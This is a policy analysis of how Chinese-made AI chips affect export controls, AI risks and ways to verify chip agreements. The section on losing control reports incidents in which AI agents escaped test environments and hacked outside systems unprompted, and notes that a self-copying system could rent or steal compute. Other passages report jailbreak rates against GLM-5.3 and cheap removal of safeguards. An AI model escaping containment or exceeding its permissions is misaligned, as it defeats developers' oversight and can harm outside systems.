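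Delay helped against this danger for a while. Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release and gave it first to trusted cyber defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but none of them worked on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but a British and an American government institute have also found Chinese models a few months behind in cyber capabilities.

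So five months was enough time to find many flaws but not to fix every computer. Over a few days in late September and early October, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to press reports cited by the House committees, the hackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had told organisations in June to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads that warning as an admission that governments can no longer limit offensive AI skills to well-meaning users.

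It is less clear whether a compute shortage reduces biological risk. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, says that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a test of virology skills, above the human average of 22.6 percent. Anyone has been able to download R1 since January 2025. A test score is weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory, so models may not have reached a dangerous level yet. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If a later open-weight model does reach a dangerous level, a six-month delay would help less than in cybersecurity, because vaccines and DNA order screening take longer to improve than software.

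Domestic inference makes no difference to either danger, because the attacker can run the model on rented or stolen chips, or on a small private server, none of which has to be in China.

### A state that wants many copies

The argument that a compute shortage reduces risk by limiting scale is strongest for governments, because a government might want to run millions of copies of a model. But several of the uses people fear most need few chips.

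A compute shortage would probably do little to limit state hacking. If each exploit took as much compute as the ones against Firefox, a state that wanted a thousand new exploits a month would need about 500,000 chip-hours, or some 700 chips running continuously. Real operations also involve choosing targets and moving through their networks, but even ten times as many chips would be a very small part of what China has.

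Mass surveillance needs more compute. If a government wanted a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 to read 10,000 tokens a day, about a long magazine article, for each of 1.4 billion people, the model would have to read 14 trillion tokens a day. At the speed LMSYS measured, an H100 reads about 565 million tokens a day, so the job would take some 25,000 H100s. Reading is prefill, which would suit Huawei's 950PR. If each 950PR does half the work of an H100, the job would take about 66,000 of them after allowing for weaker software. Huawei expects to make 750,000 this year. The model would also have to write reports, but it could limit these to the people it flagged.

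Limiting the scale of computing was probably never going to prevent the use of AI to sort messages, and foreign controls can't restrict that use now that it can run on domestic chips. Delaying better models doesn't help either, because a model good enough for the task already exists.

The translated American report describes Chinese models as good enough to support military intelligence analysis and operational planning, but not yet widely used because of their power consumption and slow responses. More chips in a distant data centre would not solve these problems, which arise from running models in the field. The Chinese armed forces would also get chips first in a shortage, as the most important Soviet projects did with computers.

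The compute limit still matters where output grows with the number of copies, as it would if agents did most of a country's weapons research or ran its logistics in a long war. On the central estimate given earlier, Huawei's 2026 chips could run about 7 million agents at once, and Nvidia's at least 26 times as many. That is a large military advantage for the United States, but whether it counts as a safety benefit depends on how one expects Washington to use it.

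### AI that speeds up AI research

A laboratory that uses AI to automate its research needs a frontier model, many copies of it, and chips to run the experiments those copies propose. Automated research is the only one of these risks that requires all three, so a compute shortage affects it most directly. McGuire points out that DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper.

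The effect should also grow as agents do more of the research. On Tadepalli's simple model of research, described earlier, a laboratory with a seventh of the experiment compute and an equally good human staff would progress about 42 percent as fast as the leader. If agents did nearly all the work, and the laboratory also had only a seventh of the chips to run them, it would progress 14 percent as fast. Past lags of six or seven months come from a period when people did most of the research, so they may be a poor guide to the next few years. However, a follower can copy published methods and distil published models, which the equation leaves out.

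Chinese-made chips weaken the compute limit without removing it. They can run AI agents, but there aren't enough chips to meet the needs of both customers and research.

A compute shortage in China does not slow American laboratories, which are closer to automating their own research. If the danger is that AI systems improve themselves faster than anyone can check them, chip controls on China do not reduce it where it is most likely to occur, unless American companies use their lead to slow down.

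### Losing control of a frontier system

Only a capable AI system could escape its developers' control, but a single copy in any laboratory could start the trouble. For example, ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reprint of a Wired article, mentions a series of recent incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments and hacked outside systems without instructions to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such incidents, and independent researchers described others.

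Chip controls would not have prevented the American incidents, and delaying Chinese developers helps only if they are less careful than American ones. The evidence that they are less careful is weaker than it looks. GLM-5.3's poor safeguards let people misuse the model, but a developer with poor safeguards against misuse could still be strict about containing agents during tests.

The number of chips in China has little effect on the risk of losing control of an AI system, because a system trying to copy itself could rent or steal computing power in any country. Publishing a model's weights matters more, since anyone who downloads them can run the model as an agent with no containment. The American lead is also too short to allow much caution. Chinese models trail by six to eight months, so if American companies paused for longer than that, a Chinese developer might have the most capable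 system when they resumed.

### Does the shortage hurt safety work in China?

Tests, monitoring and safety research all use inference compute that could serve paying customers, so a developer with few chips might skimp on them. That would make the controls partly self-defeating. The evidence is thin and indirect, and it doesn't suggest that chips are the main constraint on safety work.

Moonshot is the most telling case because it was so short of compute in July that it turned customers away. Three months later, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company frankly described how it had measured its new model's ability to write exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. Z.ai faced the same national shortage but made a different choice about a known danger. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks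 while vetted security partners tested the model. It then released them under a permissive licence.

Testing is also cheap. A developer could repeat the Firefox experiment for about $6,000, at $1,000 an attack. Monitoring a model in use costs more, because another model has to read the requests and answers, so a company short of chips has a reason to do less of it. A shortage hardly affects the monitoring of open-weight models, since the developer can't monitor copies that run elsewhere. Safeguards trained into the weights can be removed, and the House committees put the cost of doing so for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of compute.

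The table sets each risk against delay and the scale limit. The months refer to the gaps measured in 2026.

| Risk | What it takes | Delay | Scale limit | Effect of domestic inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks by small groups | One near-frontier model, a few chips, anyone | Helps for about 4 to 7 months | No help | None, since attackers find their own chips |
| Biological misuse by small groups | One model above an unknown threshold, anyone | Helps for months, while defences may take years | No help | None |
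| State hacking | A near-frontier model, perhaps thousands of chips | Helps for months | Very little help | Removes what little there was |
| Mass surveillance of text | An ordinary model, tens of thousands of chips | No help, since such models exist | Little help | Removes it |
| Large-scale military research and planning | A near-frontier model, up to millions of copies | Helps for months | Helps | Weakens it, but the gap with the United States stays large |
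| AI-driven AI research | A frontier model, many copies, chips for experiments | Helps against Chinese laboratories only | Helps against Chinese laboratories only, and more as agents replace people | Weakens it |
| Loss of control | A frontier model, one copy, any laboratory | Helps only if the later developer is less careful | Very little help | Very little |

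## Which controls still bind when the chips are made in China?

SMIC needs no foreign licence to sell processors to Huawei. But it makes them on imported machines, many of Huawei's Ascend chips carry Korean memory, and a Taiwanese factory made many of the processors Huawei used up to 2025. Controls on machines, memory and foreign manufacturing still limit how many Chinese chips there are and how fast they run. Restrictions on AI models themselves apply whatever hardware the customer owns.

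### Lithography and other tools

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterned light onto coated silicon. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

Narrowest line ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k is a factor that good factories get down to about 0.3. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, so one exposure prints lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, use 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, so their lines are about 12 nanometres wide. "7-nanometre" is the name of a chip generation, not a measurement, and the finest wires on those chips are about 20 nanometres wide.

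ASML is not allowed to sell EUV machines to China, so SMIC prints its finest layers in several DUV exposures, each slightly offset from the last. It can print smaller features the same way, but every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at the equivalent of 5 nanometres or worse until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20 percent.

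Huawei still plans to quadruple the speed of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. If denser transistors contribute a factor of 1.2, most of the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come from putting more silicon in each package. At worst, a wafer would then yield less than a third as many 970s as 950s. The lack of EUV machines therefore limits how many chips China can make as well as how fast they are.

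The controls on DUV machines and other tools are easier to evade. Many American restrictions apply only to named Chinese companies or factories, and the sponsors of a bill to change this say Beijing "easily bypasses" them through front companies (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). BIS wrote a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended it during a trade truce with China. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

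Chinese toolmakers are quickly replacing foreign ones, except in lithography. CSIS finds that their share of the home market rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025, and that they supply 40 percent of etching and thin-film deposition machines. Most of this growth is probably in tools for older kinds of chip. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60 percent of one type of furnace on SMIC's 28-nanometre line.

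Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have also reportedly built an EUV prototype, using former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. The prototype is a long way from a production tool. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began using EUV in volume only in 2019. China is following a known path and could take half as long, which would still mean the early 2030s. Epoch AI also does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

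### Congress and the allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would close many of these gaps. As introduced in April 2026, the bill would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and write restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies into law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would also give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington applied its own rules to their companies. The threat is credible because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources made in California.

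The bill covers servicing as well as sales. SMIC already owns many DUV machines, and a ban on new sales would leave those running. A ban on repairs and spare parts would affect them, though slowly, and SMIC would look for parts elsewhere. Within weeks of introducing the bill, its sponsors had softened the servicing provision and dropped a country-wide ban on one kind of etching machine.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended MATCH Act on 22 April (AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*). In June, an amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have required agencies to report within 120 days on their efforts to win over allied suppliers. By late November, negotiators were trying to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill.

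The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill goes "way too far" and that he would ask Washington not to enforce it, according to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The Netherlands has up to $9 billion in sales at stake, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

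Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thinks the bill is too broad and needs changes that could delay it until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expects enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. The Dutch have usually given way in the end. They criticised American restrictions in 2023 but introduced their own that year and have tightened them several times since.

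The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) cites AI's effect on "military affairs and the balance of power" as its justification. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* observes that the act would make controls on chipmaking tools almost impossible to change, whereas an administration can now change them at will. That would make it hard for a president to offer to lift them in exchange for safety commitments such as inspections.

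### Memory

The December 2024 rule restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the means of making it. To make HBM, a manufacturer has to etch thousands of vertical channels through each thin layer of memory, fill them with metal and bond the layers into a stack. The rule added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three kinds of software to the controls.

This control probably limits Huawei most today. Huawei's stockpile and the Shenzhen black market showed that it doesn't block all supply, but black-market prices make smuggling an expensive way to build chips in quantity.

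Chinese substitutes should come sooner for HBM than for lithography machines. Manufacturers can make older generations of HBM without EUV machines, and they rely heavily on etching and deposition, the steps where Chinese toolmakers are strongest. Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best, but Huawei plans for the Ascend 970 to have 14.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, against 4 for the 950DT, so it evidently expects much better memory by late 2028. Epoch AI forecasts that the memory controls will then matter less, just as the lack of EUV machines matters more.

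### Foreign factories

A Chinese designer could avoid SMIC's limits by having TSMC or Samsung make its chips. American rules forbid this for AI chips, but a foundry judges an order by the design and the customer's name, and either can be misleading. The most damaging known example is Huawei's purchases through Sophgo, which SemiAnalysis estimates supplied enough dies for about 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs. Those chips would amount to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire expected output for 2026.

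BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reversed the burden of proof. A factory or packaging company must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. In an April 2026 rule, BIS (2026) lists three ways to do so: relying on a BIS-approved designer, a BIS-approved packager, or a designer that meets set criteria.

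The rule of 19 November 2026 removed some of these ways for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Morrison Foerster explains that which ones remain depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Checking the parent helps against shell companies in third countries but not against owners who hide behind nominees, so the rule still depends on factories investigating their customers well.

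China cannot replace TSMC's best processes until it has better lithography, so this control should last about as long as the EUV one. As a side effect, it pushes phone and car chips from TSMC to SMIC. That should reduce the number of Ascends in the short run, but in the longer run it gives SMIC more customers, revenue and practice.

### Controls on the models

A government can also restrict the models themselves. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule requiring licenses for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies were due to comply from May of that year (Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*), but BIS never enforced the rule and deleted it in November 2026. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer operations, so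 the rule would not have covered them anyway.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used another power, ordering Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after less than three weeks.

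The order worked immediately, faster than any hardware control, and Chinese chips could not have weakened it because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. It would also have interrupted anyone harvesting the models' answers to train a rival model.

It was also very blunt, and its protection would not have lasted. Chinese open-weight models trail the best American models by about four to eight months, so withholding a model delays access to its abilities by about that long. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to respond by running models on their own hardware and keeping open-weight models in reserve. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so cutting off allies gives them a reason to adopt the models that Washington worries about.

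Export law does not stop theft of the weights either, because a licence requirement binds only companies that obey the law. The developer's security has to keep the weights from leaving the data centre, whoever made the chips inside.

### What is left to trade

Belfield proposes that a supplier renew a digital certificate on each chip as long as the buyer complies. This cannot work for Huawei chips because no foreign supplier issues their certificates. A country that runs its AI on domestic chips therefore has less to lose if it breaks an agreement. But Beijing still wants things that only foreign companies can provide, some of which would give more leverage than others.

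Lithography machines are the most valuable concession and the hardest to take back. A machine lasts for decades, and engineers can study it, so once the United States and the Netherlands agreed to sell EUV machines, they would have little left to withhold except servicing. Memory suits a gradual bargain better. Each stack goes into one chip, and a supplier could release stacks in instalments as inspections went well, much as American and Russian specialists once proposed for supercomputers. Buyers could still stockpile between instalments, and the offer loses value as Chinese memory improves.

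### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, deals with finished chips. It would require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0, according to Legis1. Like the MATCH Act, it was part of the talks on the defence bill in November.

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so:

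Distance ≤ 200 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away, which fits a data centre in Malaysia's Johor state. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay an answer but cannot make it travel faster, so a chip can appear further away than it is but not nearer. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else.

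The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". These doubts are hard to take at face value. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has since said it will require foreign "neocloud" companies, which rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify where its products are (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026)).

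The bill may turn out weaker than location signals would allow. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" inspections instead of location signals. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips back in time. The committee's version also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and covers only chips exported after that, so it would miss most of those already in China.

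The tracking system does not cover Chinese-made chips, and the computing power of those made in 2026 alone may equal about a third of what Chinese companies were expected to have by the end of that year. Tracking may also push buyers towards Huawei. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20 and cited American calls for location tracking.

### Verifying an agreement when both sides make chips

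If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit large training runs, Scher and Thiergart would verify the agreement by tracking chips from the factory onwards, because secret data centres are hard to find and many small ones could train a model together. They note that export controls make this easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments need to take part. Chip production in China reduces that advantage.

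Chips made in China can still be tracked because the country's supply chain is narrow. SMIC makes most of the advanced processors and only a few companies are trying to make HBM, so inspectors would need to watch only a handful of plants. But foreign governments can count Ascend chips only if Beijing lets inspectors in, whereas they could count the chips they supplied without asking when China depended on them.

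Chips that already exist are harder to account for. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by about 600,000 chips, so an inspector relying only on those estimates could not tell whether a Chinese declaration omitted enough chips for ten clusters the size of Meituan's.

Several proposed methods would work on chips from any maker. The ratings in the table draw on Scher and Thiergart and on Ansari, who graded 20 kinds of hardware monitoring by how close each is to being used.

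| Method | What the inspected country must allow | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Entry to data centres | Usable now | Misses undeclared sites |
| Monitoring chip factories | Entry to factories | Usable now | Misses chips made earlier |
| Electricity data and infrared images | Meter readings; nothing for images | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
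| Cloud companies' billing records | Access to records | Usable now | Leaves out private data centres |
| Re-running declared work | Code, data and a data centre both sides trust | Needs development | Neither side may trust the site |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Physical access | Needs minor changes to hardware | Training methods that need little communication |
| Secure processor fitted beside each chip | Installation and later checks | Under two years to design and test one version | Tampering by the owner |
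| Interviews and whistleblowers | Protection for staff | Usable now | A state can intimidate witnesses |

Inspectors would combine several of these to account for chip time. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 910Cs would take about 14 weeks to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to account for at least 38 of the cluster's 52 weeks in a year. They would have to account for more if the owner had found ways to use the chips more efficiently, and they would also have to add up the unexplained time at every other site.

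Software can help classify what the chips are doing. Researchers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But they tested this on cooperative users, and Ansari found no systematic test against someone trying to disguise the work, as a government hiding a forbidden training run would.

The secure processor is the most promising technical option for Chinese chips, because engineers could add it to existing hardware. It would sit between the AI chip and everything else, inside a case that reveals tampering, and record or limit what the chip does. Some designers recommend building it on open-source designs, so that both governments could check it for back doors. Ansari argues that the case only needs to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, not withstand every attack. Nobody has yet measured how much the processor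 would slow the chip down.

Meters built into AI chips would depend on the chips' maker. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Ansari thinks the chips' owners could tamper with them too easily. Huawei would have to build trustworthy meters into its own chips and let foreigners examine them. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. If work began in 2026, they would be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034. By then, China may have its own advanced lithography machines and less need for anything Washington could offer in return.

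Limits on inference would be much harder to verify than limits on training. A training cluster of 50,000 H100s draws about 70 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from an electricity company or an infrared camera. A site with 700 chips draws about one megawatt and can serve users on its own. To enforce an agreement that capped how many copies of a model each side could run, inspectors would have to find hundreds of such sites. Foreign companies' sales records would help them locate the sites that used Nvidia chips, but they would need Huawei's sales records to locate the ones that used Ascends.
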